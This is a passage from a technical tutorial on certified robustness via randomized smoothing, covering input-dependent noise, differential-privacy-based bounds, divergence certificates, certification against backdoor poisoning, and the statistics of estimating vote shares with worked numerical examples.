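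A large deletion radius can be useful even when additions are the main threat. Suppose an attacker has added five links to a network, and the smoothed classifier certifies the altered network against five deletions. The original network is five deletions away, so the certificate guarantees that the added links did not change the prediction.

The method also works when groups of positions have different noise. Bojchevski and colleagues certify changes to a network's links and to its papers' word lists together, using separate flip probabilities for each. They pair each region for the links with each region for the word lists, then multiply the two probabilities together and do the same with the two ratios. The total number of regions is therefore the number for the links times the number for the word lists.

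### The attacked input needs its own noise distribution

So far, we have always calculated the attacked probabilities using the noise that the attacked input would receive. We have to do this because a deployed classifier receives only the attacked input and its noise must be chosen from that. If we used the clean input's noise for both inputs, we would be analysing a different classifier from the deployed one.

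The mistake is easy to make with sparsity-aware noise. Suppose the attacker deletes two words, changing two ones in the clean input to zeros. The noise flips each of those ones with probability 0.6, but flips each of the zeros that replace them with probability 0.01. If we wrongly use 0.6 for both inputs, the worst-case vote share at p = 0.75 comes out as 0.55, which appears to certify the prediction, when the correct value is 0.32.

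The same problem occurs with Gaussian noise if its standard deviation depends on the image. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, found that earlier methods of this kind lacked formal guarantees. They repeat the Neyman–Pearson argument with standard deviation σ₀ for the clean image and σ₁ for the attacked one. When the two differ, the boundary of the worst classifier's accepted set is a sphere instead of a plane.

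Under the correct calculation, the noise can vary only slightly. For CIFAR-10 photographs with p = 0.999, Súkeník and colleagues show that no certificate is possible if σ₁ is below 95.3% of σ₀, however small the attacker's change. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and the total amount of noise across them is enough to identify the standard deviation, which the worst classifier can use even if the two images are almost identical.

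*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) also warns about noise that depends on the input, and states that the clean and attacked inputs must have the same noise distribution. This condition is sufficient for the standard certificate to be valid, but not necessary. Sparsity-aware noise has different distributions for the two inputs and still gives a valid certificate, because the likelihood ratio accounts for the difference.

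Methods that hide words and then fill the gaps can break the rule less visibly. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) replaces hidden words with similar ones and uses the bound for random subsets. Its proof assumes that the clean and attacked sentences give identical copies whenever the noise hides every altered position. This is true if the replacements depend only on the visible words, but the method draws them from sources such as WordNet, a synonym database, and looking up a synonym requires the hidden word. If the attacker changes "thoughtful" to "polite", the two sentences may receive different replacements in that position.

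For example, suppose the noise replaces a word with probability 0.8, choosing uniformly from a set of ten substitutes. The attacker's word also has ten substitutes, four of which are in the first set, and neither set contains either word. The masking formula gives Δ = 0.2, but the true overlap probability is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, so Δ = 0.68. At p = 0.9, the worst-case vote share is therefore 0.22 instead of 0.7.

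Wang and colleagues also discard copies whose meaning differs too much from the input, so the clean and attacked sentences may keep different copies. They report an average certified radius of 1.58 words on SST-2, a dataset of film review sentences, compared with 1.24 for plain masking. Their proof does not establish the larger radius when replacements depend on the hidden word.

*AdaptDel* applies the rule to noise that deletes words at a rate that depends on the text's length. Longer texts can usually lose a larger share of their words and remain understandable. An attacker who inserts or deletes words changes the length, and with it the deletion rate, so the proof uses one rate, ψ, for the clean text and another, ψ̄, for the attacked text.

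Let the texts have n and n̄ words, and consider a way of deleting words that leaves the same k words from both. The attacked probability divided by the clean one is

(ψ̄^(n̄ − k) × (1 − ψ̄)^k) / (ψ^(n − k) × (1 − ψ)^k).

Suppose the deletion rate is set so that ten words are kept on average, and the attacker inserts one word into a 20-word text. The deletion rate rises from 0.5 to 0.524. At a fixed rate of 0.5, the ratio would be 0.5 however many words were kept. With the changing rate, it is 0.82 if five words are kept, 0.51 if ten are and 0.32 if fifteen are. The worst classifier therefore gives the winning label first to the copies that keep the most words. If the attack lowers the deletion rate instead, it starts with the copies that keep the fewest.

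Different deletions can leave the same text. For example, deleting either "very" from "very very good" leaves "very good". This makes the exact likelihood ratio of a copy hard to compute, so *AdaptDel* sorts the deletion patterns instead. The resulting bound is valid but not necessarily tight. To certify a radius, the algorithm checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions within the budget, using the correct length and deletion rate for each. The adaptive rates increased the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average across four text datasets, while ordinary accuracy fell by at most two percentage points.

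## Deriving the same bounds from differential privacy

Differential privacy is a standard for publishing results from a database without revealing much about any one entry. It limits how far the probabilities of the results can shift when one entry changes. A robustness certificate needs the same kind of limit, with the positions in the input as the entries. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) used this connection to build PixelDP, the first certified defence to work with networks large enough for ImageNet.

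### Two bounds on a vote share

A randomized procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two inputs that differ in one entry and any set S of outputs,

Pr(output in S, first input) ≤ e^ε × Pr(output in S, second input) + δ.

When ε and δ are small, the output reveals little about which of the two inputs produced it. If both are 0, the output does not depend on the entry.

In smoothing, the procedure is the noise and the output is a noisy copy. Let S be the copies that the base classifier gives the winning label. They have probability p under the clean input and p′ under the attacked one, so p ≤ e^ε p′ + δ, which rearranges to

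p′ ≥ e^(−ε)(p − δ).

The definition also holds with the inputs in the other order. If we take the attacked input first and let S be the copies that do *not* get the winning label, then 1 − p′ ≤ e^ε(1 − p) + δ, and so

p′ ≥ 1 − δ − e^ε(1 − p).

The second bound is more useful when p is close to 1. With e^ε = 6 and δ = 0, the first bound is 0.158 and the second is 0.7 at p = 0.95. At p = 0.8, the first is 0.133 and the second is negative.

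Neither derivation makes assumptions about the base classifier, because no later computation on a noisy copy can weaken the guarantee. Privacy researchers call this the post-processing property. Lecuyer and colleagues used it to add noise after a network's first layer instead of to the image. For ImageNet, they put a small noisy network in front of an existing classifier so they did not have to retrain the classifier from scratch. They also proved that the first bound holds for average scores between 0 and 1, as well as for votes.

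When δ > 0, the certificate's bound subtracts δ from the vote share and then holds for every attack within the budget. So δ is not a probability that the certificate fails, although people often describe it as the probability that a privacy guarantee fails.

### The PixelDP condition for several classes

Suppose a rival label has clean vote share q. Applying the definition to the rival's copies, with the attacked input first, shows that its share under attack is at most e^ε q + δ. The winner keeps at least e^(−ε)(p − δ). The winner therefore stays ahead if

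p > e^(2ε) q + (1 + e^ε)δ,

where q is the largest clean share of any rival. This is the PixelDP condition.

The PixelDP condition can fail even when the two bounds above are enough for a certificate. Take e^ε = 6, δ = 0, p = 0.95 and a single rival with q = 0.05. The condition fails because the winner's minimum of 0.158 is below the rival's maximum of 0.3. But the two probabilities sum to 1, so if the rival has at most 0.3, the winner has at least 0.7, which is enough for a certificate. With two labels and the same ε and δ, the PixelDP condition requires p > 36/37 ≈ 0.973, while the second bound requires only p > 11/12 ≈ 0.917.

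The bound loosens further for Gaussian noise. Lecuyer and colleagues used the standard result that noise with σ = d√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy against a shift of length d, provided that ε is at most 1. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and two labels, the best choice of ε and δ certifies a radius of about 0.20, while the exact radius is 0.64.

### Randomized response and masking

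Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, identify uniform substitution with randomized response, which predates both fields. Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects. In the simplest version, a person's recorded answer is randomly either the truth or its opposite, so no single answer reveals the truth for certain. Uniform substitution does the same with V possible answers.

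In the star-rating example, with V = 5 and β = 0.4, a rating appears in the copy with probability 0.6 if it is the original and 0.1 if it is any particular other rating. The likelihood ratio for one changed rating therefore never falls below 1/6 or rises above 6. Noise with this property satisfies (ln 6, 0)-differential privacy. Guarantees with δ = 0 are known as *pure* privacy. In general,

e^ε = (1 − β)(V − 1)/β.

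Rose and Oprea describe the same noise using γ, the probability of replacing an item with one drawn from all V items, including the original. Their γ = 0.5 corresponds to β = 0.4 here, so confusing the two gives the wrong ε.

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and β = 0.4, e^ε is about 15,000. Pure differential privacy then guarantees almost nothing unless the base classifier errs on fewer than one noisy copy in 15,000.

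Masking does not satisfy pure differential privacy, because the attacked input can never produce a copy that shows an original word the attacker replaced. It satisfies (0, δ)-differential privacy with δ = Δ, the probability that a copy shows an altered position. Copies that hide every altered position are equally likely under both inputs, so the probability of any set of copies differs by at most Δ between the two inputs. With ε = 0, both bounds on the vote share become p − Δ, which is the exact masking certificate.

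A larger ε does not allow a smaller δ here, because the clean-only copies have total probability Δ under the clean input and 0 under the attacked one, and multiplying 0 by e^ε still gives 0. The single pair (ε, δ) = (0, Δ) therefore describes masking completely. Rose and Oprea prove this for any noise that gives each shared copy the same probability under both inputs, including random subsets of distinct training examples. If the training set contains duplicates, Δ is still valid but may be larger than necessary, because different subsets can look the same.

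### From one pair to the whole curve

Uniform substitution satisfies many (ε, δ) guarantees at once, and each gives its own two lines. For a given ε, the smallest valid δ is the largest possible value of P(S) − e^ε Q(S), where P and Q are the clean and attacked probabilities. The set that maximizes this contains exactly the copies with P(z) > e^ε Q(z), so

δ(ε) = Σ max(0, P(z) − e^ε Q(z)).

This sum is the *hockey-stick divergence*, named after the graph of max(0, t), which is flat and then rises. As a function of ε, it is also called the privacy profile.

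For one changed rating, only the original rating is more likely under the clean input, so δ(ε) = 0.6 − 0.1e^ε until this reaches 0 at e^ε = 6:

| e^ε | Smallest δ | First bound | Second bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | p − 0.5 | p − 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | (p − 0.3)/3 | 0.7 − 3(1 − p) |
| 6 | 0 | p/6 | 1 − 6(1 − p) |

The worst-case vote share is the largest of these bounds. The lines for e^ε = 3 only touch the curve at its corners, at p = 0.6 and p = 0.9, so they add nothing. This leaves

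ρ_1(p) = max( p/6, p − 0.5, 1 − 6(1 − p) ).

Filling the regions in order of their ratio gives these same three segments. At p = 0.8, pure privacy guarantees a vote share of only 0.133, while the middle line gives the exact value, 0.3. At p = 11/12, the third line gives exactly 0.5, which is the threshold for a radius of 1.

The match is not a coincidence. The curve ρ(p) only gets steeper as p rises, so it is the upper edge of all the straight lines that lie on or below it. For a line of slope λ, we want the smallest m such that p′ ≥ λp − m for every base classifier. That is the largest value of

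λp − p′ = Σ h(z)(λP(z) − Q(z)),

where h(z) is the probability that the classifier gives copy z the winning label. The sum is largest when h is 1 wherever the term in brackets is positive and 0 elsewhere, so m = Σ max(0, λP(z) − Q(z)). For λ = e^(−ε), this equals e^(−ε)δ(ε), and the line is the first privacy bound. For λ = e^ε, the line is the second privacy bound, with P and Q exchanged in the formula for δ.

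With finitely many regions, we need only the slopes that equal one of the likelihood ratios. Two changed ratings give five ratios, and so five lines. For e^ε = 1, 6 and 36, δ is 0.65, 0.30 and 0. At p = 0.95, the highest line is 0.7 − 6(1 − p), which gives 0.40. Rose and Oprea derive a closed formula for δ(ε) for any number of changed positions, so the calculation does not require a separate optimization.

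Exchanging P and Q makes no difference for uniform substitution, but it does for sparsity-aware noise on ones and zeros. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* extends the equivalence to cases where the order matters and recommends treating different types of attack separately. Taking the worst δ over all attacks before converting to a bound can weaken the certificate.

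In the earlier example with p₋ = 0.6 and p₊ = 0.01, p > 0.825 is enough to certify one change, either an addition or a deletion. Both privacy profiles have δ = 0.39 at ε = 0. If we combine them first, the bound becomes p − 0.39 over the relevant range, and the requirement rises to p > 0.89. It rises because the combined profile must also cover a mixture of the two attacks that is worse than either one at this vote share.

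### Trade-off functions

*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019), by Dong, Roth and Su, replaces the pair (ε, δ) with a curve called the *trade-off function*. Its value T(α) is the lowest miss rate (1 minus the detection rate) that the detector from the earlier testing argument can achieve with a false-alarm rate of α.

A noise distribution satisfies *f-differential privacy* if T(α) is at least f(α) for every pair of inputs that differ in one entry. A higher curve means the inputs are harder to tell apart.

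Since the worst-case base classifier corresponds to the best detector,

ρ(p) = T(1 − p).

For one changed rating, T(0.2) = 0.3, so a detector that wrongly flags 20% of clean copies as attacked must miss at least 30% of attacked ones. A label with 80% of the clean vote therefore keeps at least 30% of the vote under attack.

An (ε, δ) guarantee is the special case in which f is the larger of the two straight-line bounds, or 0 if both are negative. *Canonical Noise Distributions and Private Hypothesis Tests* (2021) credits Wasserman and Zhou (2010) and Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2017) with expressing ordinary differential privacy in terms of hypothesis tests. The trade-off function and the full privacy profile describe the same curve, the first by its height at each p and the second by its supporting lines.

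Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, apply this to Gaussian noise, for which Dong, Roth and Su had shown that

T(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − d/σ).

Setting α = 1 − p gives Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), the worst-case vote share that Cohen and colleagues found with the Neyman–Pearson lemma. PixelDP's radius is therefore smaller because it describes the noise with a single (ε, δ) pair and because of how it compares labels, not because it uses differential privacy.

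### Adding up single changes

Privacy guarantees usually cover a change to one entry. To cover r changes, one can change the entries one at a time and apply the guarantee at each step. This method, called group privacy, is valid, but the bound it gives is usually not tight.

If two ratings change and p = 0.95, the vote share is at least ρ_1(0.95) = 0.7 after the first change and at least ρ_1(0.7) = 0.2 after the second. Exact counting for two changes gives a lower bound of 0.4.

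The loss arises because no single base classifier is the worst case at both steps. To fall from 0.7 to 0.2 when the second rating changes, a classifier must never give the winning label to a copy that shows the attacker's second rating. The noise produces that rating in 10% of the clean copies, so its clean vote share is at most 0.9, not 0.95.

The loss grows with the number of changes. The stepwise method requires p > 1 − 1/(2 × 6^r) in this example:

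| Changed ratings r | p needed, exact count | p needed, one change at a time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9167 | 0.9167 |
| 2 | 0.9667 | 0.9861 |
| 3 | 0.9911 | 0.9977 |
| 4 | 0.9956 | 0.9996 |

At a radius of 4, the exact certificate allows the base classifier to err on about one copy in 227, while the stepwise certificate allows only one in 2,592.

For independent masking, the stepwise method adds 1 − β to Δ for each altered word, giving r(1 − β) for r altered words, while the true Δ is 1 − β^r. With β = 0.9, this reduces the largest possible radius from 6 to 4. For Gaussian noise, the stepwise method does not reduce the radius, because the worst classifier at every step along a straight line is a half-space facing the same direction.

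We can avoid the loss by defining "neighbouring" inputs as those that differ in up to r positions and computing δ(ε) for that definition, as Rose and Oprea's formulas do.

Ignoring extra changes is worse than adding them up loosely. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* reports that an earlier analysis of poisoned training data did not account for the larger effect of a larger attack, and derives a corrected version before comparing the two methods.

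### Rényi and other divergences

One family of certificates falls between adding up single changes and computing the exact curve. These certificates summarize the difference between P and Q in one number. An *f-divergence* is a sum of the form Σ P(z) f(Q(z)/P(z)), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. (This f is unrelated to the one in f-differential privacy.) The hockey-stick divergence is an f-divergence, and so are the Rényi divergences, up to a change of scale.

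The Rényi divergence of order a > 1 is based on

R = Σ Q(z)^a P(z)^(1−a).

It leads to a certificate in two steps. First, sorting the copies into those with the winning label and those without it cannot increase R, so the vote shares must satisfy

p′^a p^(1−a) + (1 − p′)^a (1 − p)^(1−a) ≤ R.

We then find the smallest p′ that satisfies this inequality.

For one changed rating and a = 2, R = 0.6²/0.1 + 0.1²/0.6 + 0.3 ≈ 3.92. The noise is independent across positions, so R for two changed ratings is 3.92², or about 15.3. At p = 0.95, the inequality gives p′ ≥ 0.125. The best order, a ≈ 1.1, raises the bound to 0.23.

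| Method, two changed ratings | Vote share guaranteed at p = 0.95 | p needed for a certificate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pure privacy with ε doubled | 0.026 | 0.986 |
| Exact one-change bound, applied twice | 0.20 | 0.986 |
| Best single Rényi order | 0.23 | 0.983 |
| Exact count | 0.40 | 0.967 |

A Rényi divergence is easy to compute for many positions because R multiplies across them. It gives a weaker certificate than the exact count because many different sets of ratios have the same R, and the certificate has to hold for the worst of them.

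This ranking for discrete noise resembles the history of the Gaussian bound. Rose and Oprea describe PixelDP's bound as valid but loose, and the later Rényi bound of Li and colleagues as tighter but not optimal. Cohen and colleagues then found the optimal bound. In 2020, Dvijotham and colleagues turned certification with any set of f-divergences into a small convex optimization problem. They proved that the certificate is tight if we know the hockey-stick divergences for every ε, though most choices of divergence do not give a tight certificate.

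### WordDP and the exponential mechanism

In 2021, Wenjie Wang and colleagues applied the PixelDP idea to text in a method called WordDP. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022), WordDP treats a sentence as a database and its words as the records. The certificate holds against an attacker who can substitute a limited number of words.

WordDP builds on the exponential mechanism, a standard way to make a private random choice that favours good options. For a single word, let u(x, w) be a similarity score between 0 and 1 for the original word x and a candidate w. The mechanism chooses w with probability proportional to e^(εu(x, w)/2).

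Sampling each substitute with probability proportional to e^(εu/2) satisfies (ε, 0)-differential privacy. Replacing x changes each weight e^(εu/2) by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), and the sum of the weights over all candidates by at most the same factor, so any probability changes by a factor of at most e^ε. The argument requires every word to have the same list of candidates. Otherwise the attacker could choose a word that produces substitutes the original never could, and the ratio of their probabilities would be infinite.

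Take four candidates and ε = 2. Suppose "good" has similarity 1 to itself, 0.8 to "fine", 0.6 to "nice" and 0 to "dull", and the attacker replaces it with "dull", which is similar only to itself:

| Word in the copy | Probability from "good" | Probability from "dull" | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| good | 0.350 | 0.175 | 0.50 |
| fine | 0.287 | 0.175 | 0.61 |
| nice | 0.235 | 0.175 | 0.75 |
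| dull | 0.129 | 0.475 | 3.69 |

At p = 0.8, the privacy guarantee for ε = 2 gives a worst-case vote share of 0.8/e² ≈ 0.11, while filling the four regions in order gives 0.47. The privacy guarantee allows ratios up to e² ≈ 7.4, but the largest ratio here is 3.7. The privacy argument avoids a calculation for each pair of words, which is useful with a large vocabulary, but its bound can be far too loose.

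### Combining several sources of noise

For a single discrete noise distribution, differential privacy gives at best the same bound as direct counting. It is more useful when a classifier uses several random steps, because privacy researchers have long studied how the guarantees for each step combine.

Suppose the base classifier receives two independent noisy copies of the list of ratings, and the attacker changes one rating. The likelihood ratio of the pair is the product of the ratios for each copy. With one copy and two changed ratings, the likelihood ratio is also a product of two such ratios, so both cases have the same curve and certification requires p > 0.967. Adding the two values of ε would instead give the first row of the method comparison above.

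With many different steps, there are soon too many combinations to list. But the logarithm of a product is a sum, so we can combine the distributions of the log-ratios by convolution, which gives the distribution of a sum of independent random variables. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* uses existing privacy software for this. The software approximates each distribution on a grid in a way that can only overestimate δ(ε), so the certificate remains valid.

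Its authors use the method against backdoor attacks, in which an attacker tampers with both the training data and the input to be classified. One of their cases has a simple formula. Split the training set into N parts, train a model on each, and choose one of the models at random for every vote. If the attacker can affect R parts, and noise on the test input has privacy profile δ_b(ε), the combined profile for ε ≥ 0 is

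δ(ε) = R/N + (1 − R/N)δ_b(ε).

Suppose N = 100, R = 10, and the attacker also changes one rating in the test input. Near p = 1, the worst-case vote share is 0.9 − 6(1 − p). A clean vote share of 0.95 can therefore fall no lower than 0.6, so the prediction is certified against both changes together. Rose and Oprea point out that replacing one training example can affect two parts if an example's content determines which part it belongs to.

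Rose and Oprea sample training examples at random and add noise to them. A sample may contain any number of altered examples, so they compute δ for each number and average the results, weighted by probability. The average is a valid bound, but it assumes that the base classifier has information about which examples the sample contains. A classifier without that information may be more robust than the certificate shows. On a task with only the handwritten digits 1 and 7, their method certified more than 45% of test images against a backdoor attack that altered 2% of the training examples. An earlier method, which added noise to the entire training set, gave no useful certificates when more than 0.5% of the examples were altered.

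Privacy theory also covers *adaptive* steps, in which the result of one step determines the next. Lyu and colleagues first take a noisy look at an image to choose which pixels matter, then take a second noisy look that concentrates on those pixels. The noise in the second look depends on the clean image only through the first noisy result, so the attacker can influence that noise only through a step that the guarantee already covers.

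For Gaussian noise, this adaptivity costs nothing. Several looks with standard deviations σ₁, σ₂, … have the same certified radius as one look with

σ = 1/√(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …).

Two noisy looks at an image with σ ≈ 0.71 are equivalent to one with σ = 0.5. Lyu and colleagues tested the method against attackers who may change every pixel slightly. It raised standard accuracy by up to 15 percentage points on small photographs placed against larger backgrounds, and certified accuracy by at most 1.6 points on ImageNet. The advantage depends on limiting the change to each pixel, because hiding irrelevant pixels then removes part of the attack. An attacker limited only in the total Euclidean change could concentrate the whole change on the visible pixels.

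*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) extends this to the many steps by which a diffusion model gradually turns pure noise into an image. The strength of each step's privacy guarantee may depend on earlier results. A *privacy filter* keeps the total privacy loss below a limit fixed in advance, and the certificate uses that limit.

Gaussian steps are unusually easy to compose because the result is again a Gaussian trade-off function. *Composition Theorems for f-Differential Privacy* (2025) notes that general trade-off functions are much harder to compose accurately. For discrete noise, using the privacy profile and numerical convolution is usually more practical than composing trade-off functions directly.

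Two sources of noise can sometimes be combined without differential privacy. Delattre and colleagues certify a model that receives both text and an image, with discrete noise on the text and Gaussian noise on the image. The text noise has only a few constant-ratio regions, so they apply the Neyman–Pearson argument directly and search for a single threshold for each text budget.

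## From sampled votes to a certified radius

So far we have treated the clean vote share p as known. For a neural network, we usually have to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies of the input, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence.

### The procedure

The procedure that Cohen and colleagues give for Gaussian noise also works for discrete noise. We first fix the noise distribution, the number of samples n and an error probability α. They mostly used n = 100,000 and α = 0.001. The steps for one input are:

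1. Draw a small first set of noisy copies (they used 100), classify them, and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Draw n fresh copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound L on the candidate's vote share from this count.
4. If L is at most one half, abstain.
5. Otherwise, return the candidate and the largest r for which L exceeds the threshold ρ_r⁻¹(0.5). If L is too low even for r = 1, the radius is 0.

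Using L in place of p is safe because ρ_r(p) never falls as p rises, so an underestimate can only make the radius smaller.

The second set has to be fresh because choosing a label and estimating its share from the same copies biases the estimate upward. Suppose two labels each have exactly half the vote. The bound for each label could exceed one half by chance with probability up to α, and we would always choose the label with more sampled votes, so the error probability could reach 2α. With a fresh set, we fix the label before counting its votes. If we choose the wrong label from the first set, we usually abstain after counting the second.

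### The Clopper–Pearson bound

The usual choice for L is a bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If the candidate gets k of the n votes, L is the vote share at which k or more votes would occur with probability exactly α:

Σ C(n, j) L^j (1 − L)^(n−j) = α, summing over j from k to n.

L exceeds the true share only if the count falls in an upper tail with probability at most α. We need only this one-sided bound, but many statistics libraries return a two-sided interval, so Cohen and colleagues pass 2α to theirs and keep the lower end.

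When all n votes agree, only the term Lⁿ remains, so L = α^(1/n). At α = 0.001, nine unanimous votes give L = 0.464 and ten give L = 0.501, so at least ten votes are needed to avoid an abstention.

The bound is slightly cautious because vote counts are whole numbers, so the actual error probability is usually below α. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) gives an optimal randomized version that removes this slack. It also replaces the fixed sample size with *confidence sequences*, bounds that hold simultaneously at every sample size, so we can stop sampling as soon as the result is clear. Stopping this way with Clopper–Pearson bounds would be a mistake, because each additional check of the votes adds another chance of error.

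### How many votes a radius needs

In the star-rating example, with V = 5 and β = 0.4, suppose 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label. At 99.9% confidence, L = 0.001^(1/1000) ≈ 0.9931. This exceeds the threshold of 0.9911 for three changed ratings but not the threshold of 0.9956 for four, so the certified radius is 3.

If just one of the 1,000 copies gets another label, L falls to 0.9908 and the radius to 2. Even with no dissent, larger radii need many more votes:

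| Changed ratings r | p must exceed | Unanimous votes needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9167 | 80 |
| 2 | 0.9667 | 204 |
| 3 | 0.9911 | 774 |
| 4 | 0.9956 | 1,571 |
| 5 | 0.9988 | 5,683 |

With 100,000 unanimous votes, a hundred times as many as in the first example, L is about 0.99993 and the radius is 8, which is only five changes larger.

If p were exactly 1, the radius under uniform substitution would be unlimited, but no sample can establish that p is 1. After 1,000 unanimous votes, up to 0.69% of the probability could still belong to copies with another label. The worst-case classifier gives that other label to the copies that an attack makes much more common. Gaussian noise has the same limitation. Cohen and colleagues calculate that certifying a radius of 4σ at 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000 samples, even if the base classifier is never wrong.

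Masking often needs fewer votes because its radius is capped. When five of 20 words are visible, the largest possible radius is 2, and 128 unanimous votes are enough to certify it.

### What the confidence level covers

The 99.9% refers to the random draw of copies, not to the share of attacks the certificate covers. If L is at or below the true vote share, the certificate holds against every attack within the radius. The stated radius may be too large if L is above the true vote share, which happens with probability at most α.

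This statement covers one input. Over a test set of m inputs, a few certificates may be wrong, and the measured certified accuracy A may be slightly too high. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction. With probability at least 1 − η, the true certified accuracy is at least

(A − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/η)/m) − ln(1/η)/(3m)) / (1 − α).

This gives 0.480 for their 500 ImageNet photographs, with A = 0.49 and α = η = 0.001. They judged the difference negligible and reported the uncorrected figures.

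To guarantee that *every* certificate in the set is correct, we need a smaller α for each one. The probability that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of their error probabilities, so we can use α/m for each input (the Bonferroni correction). In their detector experiments, Chen and colleagues certify 50 prompts at 99% confidence each and do not correct for the number of prompts. If every bound had the full 1% error probability and the samples were independent, all 50 would hold with probability about 0.61. Using α = 0.0002 for each would raise the joint confidence to 99%.

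The certificate also applies to an ideal smoothed classifier that knows the exact vote shares, whereas in practice the classifier has to estimate them by sampling. Cohen and colleagues have it abstain unless the top label clearly beats the second in a two-sided binomial test. With α = 0.001 and 100 votes split between two labels, the top label needs at least 67. On ImageNet, their classifier abstained on 12% of photographs with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

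An attack within the certified radius cannot push the correct label's share down to one half, but it may bring the share close enough that the classifier often abstains. Certifying a threshold somewhat above one half can prevent this.

### When to bound the runner-up

The procedure assumes that every vote the winner does not get might go to a single rival. With several labels, we can instead use the multi-label test from the section on sorting outcomes. Bojchevski and colleagues apply the Bonferroni correction to this test by dividing α by the number of labels. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) splits the error probability in the same way over three bounds for each of M sets of outputs.

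The correction is worthwhile when the remaining votes are spread over many labels. Suppose the winner gets 6,000 of 10,000 votes and nine rivals share the rest about equally. Dividing α = 0.001 by ten gives a lower bound of about 0.58 on the winner's share and an upper bound of about 0.05 on each rival's. If five of 20 words are visible, Δ = 0.25 for one changed word, so the multi-label test requires a lead of more than 2Δ = 0.5. The lead is at least about 0.53, so the radius is 1. The two-label test certifies nothing here because it requires p > 0.75 and the lower bound is only about 0.58.

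When almost all the votes agree, the correction can reduce the radius. Suppose the earlier example of 1,000 unanimous votes had ten possible labels. Dividing α by ten lowers L from 0.9931 to 0.9908. Each other label has no votes and an upper bound of 0.0092, which equals 1 − L, so the multi-label test has no advantage to offset the lower L, and the radius falls from 3 to 2.

Cohen and colleagues found that most of the remaining votes usually went to one runner-up, so they used the two-label test. We should choose between the tests before seeing the votes. Otherwise, we need to divide α between them as well.

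### Counting every copy

Sampling is unnecessary when the noise has few outcomes. A 20-word text has 15,504 masked copies with five visible words, far fewer than the 100,000 samples that Cohen and colleagues draw. Classifying all of them gives p exactly, so the certificate has no probability of error. This requires a base classifier that always gives the same label to the same copy.

Under independent masking, a text of n words has 2ⁿ copies, or 65,536 for 16 words. Their probabilities differ, so we have to weight each vote by β^h(1 − β)^(n−h), where h is the number of hidden words. Substitution produces more copies, from 125 for a list of three ratings to about 10¹⁴ for a list of 20.

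With a full count, p can be exactly 1. If the base classifier gives all 125 lists the same label, the radius is unlimited, but establishing this requires checking every possible list.

For some models, we can calculate p exactly without listing the copies. Lee and colleagues do this for decision trees that test each feature at most once. At each node, we know the probability that the noise sends a copy left or right. Suppose it sends a copy right with probability 0.8 and left with probability 0.2, and the label's vote share is 0.9 in the right branch and 0.3 in the left. The node's vote share is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. Repeating this from the leaves to the root gives p.

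### Exact arithmetic

The thresholds also need careful computation, because under substitution noise on a full-size photograph, a single noisy copy can have a probability far below the smallest number that ordinary floating-point arithmetic can represent. Working with logarithms keeps these probabilities from rounding to zero, but Lee and colleagues warn that it leaves rounding errors of unknown size.

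If the noise probabilities are fractions, we can multiply them all by a common denominator and compute with exact integers. In the ratings example, a copy shows the original rating with probability 6/10 and each other rating with probability 1/10. For two changed ratings, the five regions have clean probabilities of 36/100, 36/100, 21/100, 6/100 and 1/100. The threshold is 93/100 + 22/600 = 29/30.

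When we convert this threshold to a decimal, we have to round it up to 0.9667. Rounding down to 0.9666 would certify an input with L = 0.96665, even though its worst-case vote share is just below one half. Lee and colleagues round their thresholds up at the twentieth decimal place. To avoid the same error, we should also round L down, and round up Δ and any upper bound on a rival's share.

Bojchevski and colleagues group copies by the altered positions alone, which avoids most of the extremely small numbers, but they still use a multiple-precision library.

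### Choosing the noise level

Stronger noise lowers the threshold for a given radius, but it also lowers p. A sensible first step is to choose a target radius and rule out the noise levels that can never certify it.

Under the masking formula, a 200-word text with three altered words cannot be certified if more than 41 words are visible. Certification requires a vote share p > 0.772 with 20 visible words and p > 0.643 with ten. Reducing the number of visible words from 20 to ten therefore helps a typical text if its vote share falls by less than 0.13. For independent masking, the vote share must exceed 3/2 − β^r. At r = 2, this threshold is 0.86 for β = 0.8 and 0.69 for β = 0.9.

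How much p falls depends on the data and the model, so we have to measure it. We can compute certified accuracy at the target radius on a separate validation set for several values of k or β, and keep the value that scores highest. Lee and colleagues found that light noise gave higher certified accuracy on ImageNet at small radii, while heavier noise did better at large ones. Bojchevski and colleagues saw the same pattern on citation networks, where ordinary accuracy differed by at most 2% between noise levels, so one could choose the level almost entirely by the size of attack to guard against.

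The choice has to be the same for every input, because these thresholds assume that the clean and attacked versions receive the same level of noise.

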